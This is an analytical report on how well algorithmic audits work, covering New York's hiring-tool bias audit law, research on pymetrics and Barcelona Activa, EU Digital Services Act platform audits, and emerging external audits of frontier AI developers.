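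The audit also leaves out disability, age and pregnancy, so it would detect the screener's penalty for career breaks only to the extent that the penalty lowered the rate for women or for some racial group. DCWP wrote two drafts of its rules and held two public hearings before adopting the final version in April 2023 (DCWP, *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144*, 2023). Groves and colleagues analysed the public comments and, according to Gerchick and colleagues, concluded that industry lobbying had shaped both the definition of a covered tool and the short list of protected groups.

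### What missing data can hide

Many applicants don't state their sex or race, so an auditor can't put them in a group. Suppose the software selects 40 of 100 applicants known to belong to one group, and the most selected group has a selection rate of 50%. The reported ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80, just high enough to pass, but it leaves out another 50 applicants who have no recorded group.

| What the auditor assumes about the 50 | The group's selection rate | Impact ratio |
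|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% | 0.80 |
| All belong to the group, and none were selected | 40 ÷ 150 = 27% | 0.53 |
| All belong to the group, and all were selected | 90 ÷ 150 = 60% | 1.20 |

The true ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. At 1.2, this group would have the highest selection rate, so the auditor should give it a ratio of 1 and the other group a ratio of 0.50 ÷ 0.60 = 0.83.

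For *s* people selected out of *n* known members of a group, *m* people with no recorded group, and a top rate of *t*, the limits are:

lowest ratio = *s* ÷ [(*n* + *m*) × *t*]

highest ratio = (*s* + *m*) ÷ [(*n* + *m*) × *t*]

An auditor can narrow the range because the employer knows which of the 50 people the software selected, even if it doesn't know their race. Suppose it selected 20 of them. The ratio is lowest if only the 30 rejected people belong to the group, which gives a selection rate of 40 ÷ 130 = 31% and a ratio of 0.62. It is highest if only the 20 selected people do, which gives a rate of 60 ÷ 120 = 50% and a ratio of 1, so the auditor still can't say whether the tool passes.

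Even an audit result well above the passing threshold can change if a few people's group membership is unrecorded. If the software selects 45 of the 100 known applicants from a group, the ratio is 0.90, but counting 13 rejected applicants who were not recorded as members of the group would lower it to just below 0.80.

These limits are worst cases. If the unrecorded applicants resemble the others, the reported ratio is about right. But people who expect discrimination may be more likely to leave the question blank, and a reader can't tell from the published summary whether that happened.

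### What employers published

Very few audits appeared at first. In an early search, Fleischer-Black found results from five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). Gerchick and colleagues searched until early November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. The six team members spent hundreds of hours searching, because they knew of no public city archive and employers put the audits in different places on their websites. Some employers or auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, so anyone who wanted to know whether a ratio had improved would have needed to save a copy the year before.

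In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, and 83% of the audits lacked some demographic data. After allowing for the missing data, Gerchick and colleagues found that the tools could often be violating the four-fifths rule. They also criticised the audits for combining data in ways that readers couldn't follow and for using test data badly.

The 53% isn't the share of biased tools, because an audit can report dozens of ratios, some of them for very small groups. Wright and colleagues collected 13 different reports containing 386 ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8. That looks far more reassuring than the 53% but is compatible with it. The reports averaged about 30 ratios each, and if each ratio independently had a 4% chance of being low, 1 − 0.96³⁰ = 71% of reports would contain at least one low ratio. Later writers sometimes misreport the 96% as the share of *audits* that passed,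 which makes the tools look much better than they were.

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report says that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. The difference doesn't show how many companies broke the law, because some of that software only stores applications, and some of the companies may not have used it to hire in New York.

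Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance". Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has no such software, or has concluded that its software is exempt. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers should have published an audit. For the same reason, nobody could say how many Canadian departments had skipped their impact assessments.

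Groves and colleagues also studied audit providers, who had trouble getting the data they needed. Some feared that the law's loose wording would help bad actors pick favourable data or comply in name only. For example, an employer could commission an audit privately, dislike the result, and decide that the law doesn't cover its software. If employers do this, the published audits will overrepresent tools that did well.

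Some employers responded to the law by avoiding the tools, even though the city wasn't enforcing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. This could help applicants whom a bad tool would have rejected, or hurt them if the recruiters who replaced the tool were more prejudiced. Columbia News Service didn't compare the people hired before and after.

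### How the city has enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called DCWP's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DCWP relied mainly on complaints and had received only two, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). The auditors found a likely reason for the low number when they called the city's 311 helpline posing as complainants. DLA Piper reports that 75% of these calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes one caller who was told to complain to the employer.

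Hiring software may be biased even if no one complains, because applicants rarely have enough information to detect bias. A nurse rejected by a screening program doesn't see its scores, and she can't tell from one rejection whether it treats women differently.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way employers posted the results. Several of these could concern the same company, so the count doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. DCWP hadn't followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

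The choice of companies was a bigger weakness. DCWP took the 32 from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits and so had at least tried to comply. It did not check any employers that had published nothing.

DCWP had some excuse. In June 2025 its commissioner told the City Council that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). But DCWP also replied to the state's auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This isn't convincing, because the agency waits for complaints and its complaint line doesn't work, so it wouldn't see such evidence.

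Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the state's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints and use the technology office's expertise. It didn't agree to investigate why complaints were so rare, to look for violations without waiting for a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had found. The changes should help DCWP handle complaints better, but it is still unlikely to contact employers that ignore the law.

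#### What followed in 2026

New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026*, adopted in January, didn't change the bias audit. It requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including how the city hires them, but sets no deadline for the study. In May a council member proposed a new office within DCWP that would receive complaints about AI and could recommend enforcement but not impose penalties. In late August DCWP's web page on hiring tools still listed only the 2021 law, its original rule and the accompanying questions and answers.

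DCWP has become more aggressive in other areas. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026), given by the agency's new commissioner in May, lists its recent successes, including $5 million from three delivery apps and $1.5 million from Dunkin' and Taco Bell franchisees. None of the listed cases involved Local Law 144. The agency's budget allows for 561 staff, the most ever, but only 409 of those positions were filled.

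Enforcement may therefore increase. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. In November, the law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools and prepare for DCWP to contact them. Lawyers who sell compliance advice have a reason to stress the risk, but the advice is sensible for employers that have ignored the law until now.

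Federal enforcement is moving in the opposite direction. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes a June federal memo arguing that enforcement based on disparate impact, meaning unequal results without proof of intent, contradicts the main law against job discrimination. That would make a low published ratio less likely to prompt a federal investigation. States can still act. Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), so an employer there can't comply merely by publishing a bad result.

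### The pymetrics case

pymetrics sold software that judged applicants by how they played online games. The games measured traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to tell at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its database. If an applicant's play resembled the employees' closely enough to score above 0.5, the software recommended that person. The average position attracted about 2,400 applications, so recruiters were unlikely to consider anyone it didn't recommend.

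Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before use. In 2021 outside researchers published an audit that the company had funded. They inspected seven models and found that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. The company's own researchers compared selection rates across all applications and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under American guidelines.

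*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses pymetrics' records of what happened to real applicants. The data covered 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. pymetrics supplied the data but had no right to edit or veto the research.

They first repeated the company's overall comparison and got a similar result. Then they examined each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

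| Group | Recommended, all positions together | Ratio to White rate | Positions examined | With adverse impact | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |

The overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, above the threshold, but 136 of the 772 positions examined showed adverse impact against them. An example with two hypothetical jobs shows how both can be true.

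| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Job B | 65 of 100 | 57 of 100 | 1.14 |
| Both jobs | 105 of 200 | 117 of 200 | 0.90 |

A Black applicant rejected for one job does not benefit from a higher selection rate at another, so American guidelines assess each job separately. But New York's guidance lets a software company pool data from several employers for an audit. A pooled audit of pymetrics could have published the 0.90 figure and left out the 136 positions.

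The last column corrects for the number of tests. If researchers test 772 positions, some will show a significant gap by chance even if the software is fair. Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter standard so that, on average, no more than 5% of the flagged positions are false alarms. About 82 positions remained, of which perhaps four would be false alarms. The corrected figure is the better estimate of how widespread the problem was. A regulator choosing where to investigate might reasonably start from the longer, uncorrected list, since an investigation can rule out the false alarms.

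Nearly 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of the 82 affected positions. If the software had recommended Black applicants to those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have reached recruiters. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants was 29,320.

These figures describe lost chances of an interview, which is much closer to harm than a model's error rate. They don't show how many people missed out on a job, because the researchers had no data on hiring. The researchers also didn't test whether the games predicted good work, so an employer might be able to justify some of the gaps.

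Race data was missing here too, for about 60% of applicants, and the researchers could examine only positions where at least 30 applicants had given their race. They expect that they undercounted the people affected, and they are surely right about the total number. But the share of positions with adverse impact could be higher or lower than 10.6%, because nobody knows how the software treated people of different races among the applicants who didn't give theirs.

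#### Why the earlier audit missed it

The 2021 audit may still have been right, because it tested whether pymetrics built its models as it said it did. A constraint that works on the training data can fail on the people who later apply. Amsterdam's reweighted welfare model failed in much the same way.

Seven models were also too few to give much assurance. If 10.6% of positions had adverse impact, an audit of the real outcomes for seven random positions would have had a 46% chance (0.894⁷) of finding no problem. With 50 positions, the chance would have been below 1%.

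An audit of any one position would also have missed a harm that arises when many employers use the same supplier. pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so someone who did badly could carry those results from one employer to the next. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If the decisions had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 42%, the figure would have been about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected by every company was close to what independent decisions would produce.

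The researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant got recommendations from at least 52. But an applicant would need to apply to about 25 positions to be almost sure of getting a recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. A recommendation only gets the application to a recruiter.

The records show what a pooled audit can miss. They end in December 2022, about six months before New York began enforcing Local Law 144, so they can't show whether the law had any effect.

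### An audit of a whole hiring process

A fair tool can also be part of an unfair hiring process. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, August 2026) reports an audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, which finds candidates for employers. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022.

The process has seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst turns the requirements into search terms. The analyst then searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, which returns matching profiles. The analyst picks a shortlist from these, and the employer interviews candidates and makes the final choice.

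Overall, the process looked fair to women, who were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. That gives an impact ratio of about 0.93, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The shortlists looked less fair when Galdón-Clavell split them by type of job.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
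| Pay of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Pay above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men in the part-time and lowest-paid jobs and worse in the others. In 15 of 20 sectors, the vacancies the agency matched to women had lower minimum pay than those it matched to men. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labour force but didn't appear in the data. The auditors couldn't establish whether the agency had failed to reach them or somebody had removed them from the records.

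The audit also couldn't establish why women did worse. The data didn't include candidates' qualifications or experience, so differences in these could explain some of the gap. TalentClue lets users filter people by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether analysts used those filters or which search terms they chose. The company didn't disclose how it ranks profiles. Without this information, the agency doesn't know whether to retrain its analysts, change its supplier or challenge the employers' requirements.

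Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit like New York's would have cleared this system. That is plausible, because New York's audits don't have to separate full-time from part-time jobs, and they ignore age. But they calculate the ratio at the point where the tool selects or scores people, while the reassuring 0.93 covers the whole process from registration to hiring. Also, an analyst picks the shortlist, so New York's rules might not cover TalentClue at all.

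The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, partly because the overall shortlisting rate halved, from about 18% to 9%. But if the two groups were about equal in size, the ratio of the lower rate to the higher also rose, from roughly 0.69 to 0.87. Galdón-Clavell found no record of a retrained model or any deliberate effort that would explain the improvement. If Barcelona had introduced yearly bias audits in 2019, researchers comparing results before and after would probably have credited the audits.

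Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring by the agency, with support from outside evaluators. Her firm, Eticas, audits AI systems and could benefit from that advice, but the changing gap is a good reason to follow it.

### Whether audits have made hiring fairer

No published study appears to show that bias audits have made hiring fairer. Research on Local Law 144 measures whether employers published audits, what the audits contained and how well the city enforced the law. The pymetrics records stop too early to show an effect, and Barcelona had no audit requirement to test. None of this research compares applicants' chances at audited employers with those at similar unaudited employers.

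The law may still have had some effect. A software company that expected an audit may have fixed its model first, and the published ratios wouldn't show the improvement. Some employers did stop using their tools. But a large effect would be surprising, because the law puts little pressure on employers. They can keep using a tool whatever its ratio and judge for themselves whether the law covers them, and the law relies on an agency that had found one problem in two years.

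Researchers could find out with records like those from pymetrics, if the records covered a long period before and after July 2023. For employers that hire both in New York and elsewhere, they could compare how the gap between Black and White applicants changed for jobs in each place. They would need to measure each position separately and include employers that stopped using the software or declared it exempt. The effect would still look smaller than it was if a software company improved one model for all its clients, because jobs outside New York would be affected too.

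The required sample size is feasible. Detecting a rise in Black applicants' selection rate from 40% to 42% with a simple comparison takes about 9,500 Black applicants in each group. Comparing changes over time would roughly double that number, and similarities among applicants for the same job would raise it further. The pymetrics data contains about 155,000 applications from Black applicants over four years, but only some would have been for jobs in New York. Researchers would therefore probably need records from several software companies. New York's law gives them no right to request those records.

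## Yearly risk assessments and audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission decides which services these duties apply to and publishes the list, whereas New York leaves each employer to decide whether its audit law applies. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to the list in August 2026.

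### The yearly cycle

| Step | Article | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | 34 | The platform looks for "systemic risks" in its design, its algorithms and the way people use it |
| Mitigate | 35 | It takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |
| Audit | 37 | It hires an independent firm, which judges each duty "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" and recommends changes |
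| Respond | 37 | It carries out the recommendations or explains why it won't |
| Publish | 42 | It publishes the assessment, the audit and its response, with confidential parts removed |

Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and users' wellbeing. A platform must also assess these risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. But *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) points out that the law doesn't settle which indicators would show that a platform is infringing people's rights.

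The Commission, not the auditor, can punish a company. It can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, order it to change its practices, and impose further penalties for each day it ignores a decision. A company can avoid a fine by offering binding commitments before the final decision. National authorities enforce the DSA's lighter rules for smaller platforms.

### One finding about X's recommender systems

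Article 34(2) requires platforms to consider how their recommender systems, which choose what to show each user, influence each systemic risk. X, formerly Twitter, has nine such systems. In X's *Independent Audit* (2024), the auditor FTI Consulting reached a negative conclusion on Article 34(2). X's risk assessment mentioned the required topics, but FTI saw no evidence that X had examined them robustly. FTI recommended a full risk assessment of each recommender system and continuous monitoring.

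Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. FTI also criticised X for considering only how this policy might reduce risk, and not how it might add to risk (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*).

X refused to carry out these recommendations. In its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), published a month after the audit, X said that the Commission was already investigating whether X complied with Article 34(2), that the article's meaning was uncertain, and that FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's decision. X offered no alternative measure.

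X then replaced FTI with another firm, BDO. Because of the same investigation, BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gives no conclusion on Article 34(2). The next year's audit therefore didn't include the finding, even though X hadn't fixed the problem and nobody had shown that FTI was wrong. X handled a milder finding about the same software differently.

| | Explain the recommender systems clearly (Article 27(1)) | Assess the risks of each recommender system (Article 34(2)) |
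|---|---|---|
| FTI, 2024 | Positive with comments | Negative |
| X's response | Add two sentences to its terms of service | Wait for the Commission |
| BDO, 2025 | Positive or positive with comments | No conclusion |

X reasonably worried about paying for changes that the Commission might later reject, but it is hard to see how any ruling could make a written risk assessment of each recommender system a mistake. Even so, accepting the finding would not have guaranteed less harm, because FTI was asking for better analysis and monitoring and had not measured how much harmful content the systems showed people.

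The audit may have had some effect before it ended. One of the nine systems lacked an option that doesn't rely on profiling the user, and X added one, though too late for FTI to test it properly.

### What the auditors concluded

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two years of audits. KPMG also audits platforms, including TikTok, so it has an interest in the system appearing to work well.

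| | First year (19 services) | Second year (23 services) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Most overall opinions are negative because a single failed duty makes the overall opinion negative. In X's second audit, BDO judged no individual duty negative but still gave a negative overall opinion because it had reached no conclusion on ten duties. The overall opinion is therefore a poor way to compare platforms.

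The three percentages for individual duties add up to 100% in each year, so they appear to leave out every duty on which an auditor reached no conclusion. KPMG describes the change in these percentages as a steady improvement, but the negative share could fall without any platform changing. If auditors judge 100 duties and find 11 negative, then decline to judge three of those 11 the next year, the negative share falls from 11% to 8 out of 97, or 8.2%. X's change of auditor had this effect on the figures for risk assessment. The second year also included four newly audited services.

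In the first year, X was the only company to get a negative conclusion on Articles 34 and 35, the core duties to assess and reduce risk. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok got no conclusion on them. In the second year, 30% of services got a positive conclusion on reducing risk, 43% got a positive conclusion with comments, 9% got a negative one and 17% got none.

Auditors often decline to judge whether a platform meets duties that the Commission is investigating. They do so because an industry group whose members include BDO, KPMG, EY and Deloitte advises them not to judge many of these duties, since the Commission may have important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. In the first year, EY skipped 14 provisions for Facebook on these grounds. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds no such exemption in Article 37, and FTI's audit of X shows that an auditor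 can reach a conclusion during an investigation. When auditors decline, the public gets no independent judgement on the duties that the regulator has most reason to suspect a platform of breaching.

### How auditors set their criteria

The DSA uses words such as "timely" and "frequently" without defining them. Holznagel found that EY copied the criteria for its Facebook audit from the law's text and added Meta's own definitions where the company had supplied them. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

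| Wording in the law | Meta's definition for Facebook |
|---|---|
| Handling complaints in a "timely" manner | Within 72 hours |
| "Frequently" posting illegal content | Seven violations in a year, followed by a 24-hour block |
| "Reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18 | The age the user gave |

Publishing these definitions is useful because outsiders can challenge them. But an auditor who accepts them checks whether Meta follows its own reading of the law. Under the last definition, a 12-year-old who claims to be 19 counts as an adult, so Facebook can pass the audit while profiling her for advertising.

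Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on the same rules. YouTube's auditors said they had checked "with reasonable accuracy" that the platform could tell minors from adults, but published no accuracy figure or method. TikTok's auditors said they lacked the evidence to judge whether users' settings had properly changed their recommendations throughout the year. YouTube got a positive conclusion and TikTok a negative one, so a platform could look worse because its auditors were open about missing evidence. The researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests.

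In the first year, most auditors checked whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a measure, but rarely whether the measure worked. EY expressly gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms. FTI asked X how it knew that its safeguards worked and found only one metric, the amount of bad content that users reported after X's systems had missed it. That number would rise if X made reporting easier and fall if users stopped reporting.

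Solarova and colleagues want auditors to create simulated users and record what the platform shows them. They cite an earlier study in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who checked only that TikTok provides explanations would have missed that these were false.

### Where enforcement cases began

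| Case | Result | Start of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| X, transparency | €120 million fine, December 2025 | December 2023 |
| TikTok, advertising transparency | Binding commitments, late 2025 | February 2024 |
| TikTok, addictive design | Preliminary finding, February 2026 | February 2024 |
| AliExpress, illegal products | €550 million fine, July 2026 | Before its first audit report |
| Meta, scam advertisements | Preliminary finding, December 2026 | April 2024 |

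PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* gives the dates of the TikTok investigation. AliExpress's penalty was the largest so far under the DSA (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*). The Commission had already acted against another marketplace, Temu (Chávarri, 2026, *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*). Temu had published no audit report by December 2025.

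The Commission opened all five cases in the table before the platforms' first audit reports, so none of them can have begun with a DSA audit. Investigations usually began with the regulator's own inquiries. KPMG counted 58 formal requests for information, which had led to 15 investigations by January 2026. Complaints received through regulators in Ireland, Czechia and Austria also contributed to the Meta case. Investigations opened since 2025 would be a fairer test of whether audits can trigger enforcement.

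The yearly risk assessments have been more useful to the Commission. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had generated billions of views in the EU, and that Meta's first four yearly assessments had identified this risk, which stayed largely unchanged. A company that reports a risk every year can't easily claim later that it didn't know about it. The first audit of Facebook didn't help here because EY had declined to judge whether Facebook met its duties to assess and reduce risk. Meta can still contest the preliminary findings.

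### Whether users see less harmful content

Nobody appears to have published a measured fall in users' exposure to harmful content that can be traced to a DSA assessment or audit. The closest case is TikTok Lite Rewards, a programme that gave people points for tasks such as watching videos. Albert cites it as an example of what can happen when a platform neglects the assessment required before a risky launch. TikTok withdrew the programme from the EU after the Commission intervened, so users there were no longer exposed to it. But the regulator, not an auditor, brought this about, and the case doesn't show whether people spent less time on TikTok as a result.

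KPMG reports that several platforms have also stopped showing minors any advertisements. This probably reduced the number of children whom advertisers target, but the audits may have added little, because the DSA itself bans profiling-based advertising to minors. The change also helps only children whom the platform recognises as minors.

Platforms could measure how often users see scam advertisements fairly cheaply. Suppose scams account for 0.2% of advertisement views and a platform wants to detect a fall to 0.15% the next year. With the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, reviewers would need to check about 110,000 randomly chosen views each year. At 30 seconds per view, checking both years' samples would take about 1,800 hours, roughly one employee's working year. The required sample would be larger in practice because the same advertisement appears in many views, but a company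 of Meta's size could afford it. Measuring how much money people lost would also require data from banks.

Linking a fall in exposure to the audits is harder, because every platform on the Commission's list must be audited. Reddit and Roblox were among three services added in August 2026. Researchers could measure exposure on both before their first audits, then compare the change afterwards with the change on platforms that already had audits. They would need to start soon, because X had four months from joining the list to complete its first risk assessment, and on the same timetable the new services' assessments are due around December 2026.

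### The dispute over the system's value

The European Commission expected the published audits to bring a "step-change" in transparency and give the public a basis for comparing platforms. The reports have made comparison possible to some extent, and Holznagel, KPMG and Solarova's team have all used them for this. According to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms*, an EU review of systemic risks found serious dangers but considered the companies' measures generally effective. The later finding against Meta suggests that this assessment was too generous for scam advertising.

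Platforms object that the law is vague and that auditors and regulators read too much into it. X rejected FTI's advice on checking users' ages partly because the DSA doesn't oblige platforms to collect extra personal data to identify minors. TikTok called the Commission's preliminary findings on addictive design "categorically false" (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*). The complaint about vagueness has some merit, and is also a reason for auditors to explain how they interpret each duty instead of adopting their client's definitions.

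Albert's main criticism is that a platform can replace an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one. Only two of the 19 services in the first round, X and AliExpress, changed auditors for the second, so this isn't yet common. Auditors' refusal to judge compliance with duties under investigation affects more platforms and would be easier to fix. The Commission wrote the detailed audit rules and could add that an open investigation doesn't justify withholding a conclusion, but by December 2025 it hadn't formally addressed the practice.

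## External audits of frontier AI developers

Frontier developers are the companies that make the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best. Outsiders have tested these companies' models for several years, but auditing the companies themselves is newer, and most of the promises to allow it date from the autumn of 2026.

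### From a test result to a safeguard

Most frontier developers have published a safety framework, a document that explains what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. In it, each company names a risk, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes how capable a model would have to be to need extra protection. The company then tests new models for that capability. If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to add certain safeguards before release.

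In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards under its framework because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a threshold for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards included filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security for the model's weights, since a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filters.

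The company sets the thresholds and can change them. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI can adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

An outside evaluation measures what the model can do, while an audit of the company checks whether it followed its framework. Suppose a developer promises to release a model only if its filters stop 99% of requests for help with a pathogen. Outside evaluators send 1,000 such requests, and the filters stop 995. That result would be correct for the filters they tested, but an auditor might then discover that the company loosened the filters a week after the test because customers complained, or that one large customer has a version with no filters.

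Brundage and colleagues list both problems among four ways in which an accurate finding about one part of a company can mislead people about the whole. The third is that safe components can be unsafe together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when other software lets it carry out a long series of actions. The fourth is uneven security, where a company protects its public service well but leaves the model weights exposed on a research server. At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

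Whether a company has kept its own rules can also depend on how the rules are interpreted. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. More testing for hacking ability couldn't settle that dispute, but an auditor could have asked OpenAI before the release how it interpreted the requirement.

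### What the rules require

| | Start | Outside assessment | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Not required, but companies must disclose how they use it | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Not required | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU code of practice | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Required for the riskiest models, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
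| White House accord | September 2026 | Promised | None |

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law lets the state's attorney general enforce frameworks that were previously voluntary. But each company still writes its own framework, so it can reduce what it has to comply with by committing to less.

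The RAISE Act, as New York agreed to amend it, is similar. It gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them.

The EU's code is voluntary, but a company can follow it to show that it meets the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The safety chapter covers models that could pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody suitable. The required qualifications include expertise in the risk and adequate security. The code mainly requires outsiders to evaluate the model, not to audit the whole company. Meta refused to sign the code when it appeared in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

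### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should have controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An external auditor or evaluator independently assesses the controls, and a committee of independent board members oversees the other three layers.

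The accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies have now agreed with the government. SpaceX is now listed in place of xAI, which it owns.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
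| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

Companies must hire an auditor a month before they must have any minimum standards for the auditor to check. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House calling them "minimum internal standards", so each company may end up writing the criteria for its own audit. Auditors also have no deadline to finish, so the board committee could meet before the auditor has found anything.

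A company could meet every deadline and have completed only the first of the five steps towards less harm, which is that someone uses the tool. It would also face no penalty for missing the deadlines. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a start. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies.

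#### Who counts as an auditor

The accord also doesn't define who may be an auditor, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is now checking, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their commercial relationships, independent review of their work and, where appropriate, accreditation.

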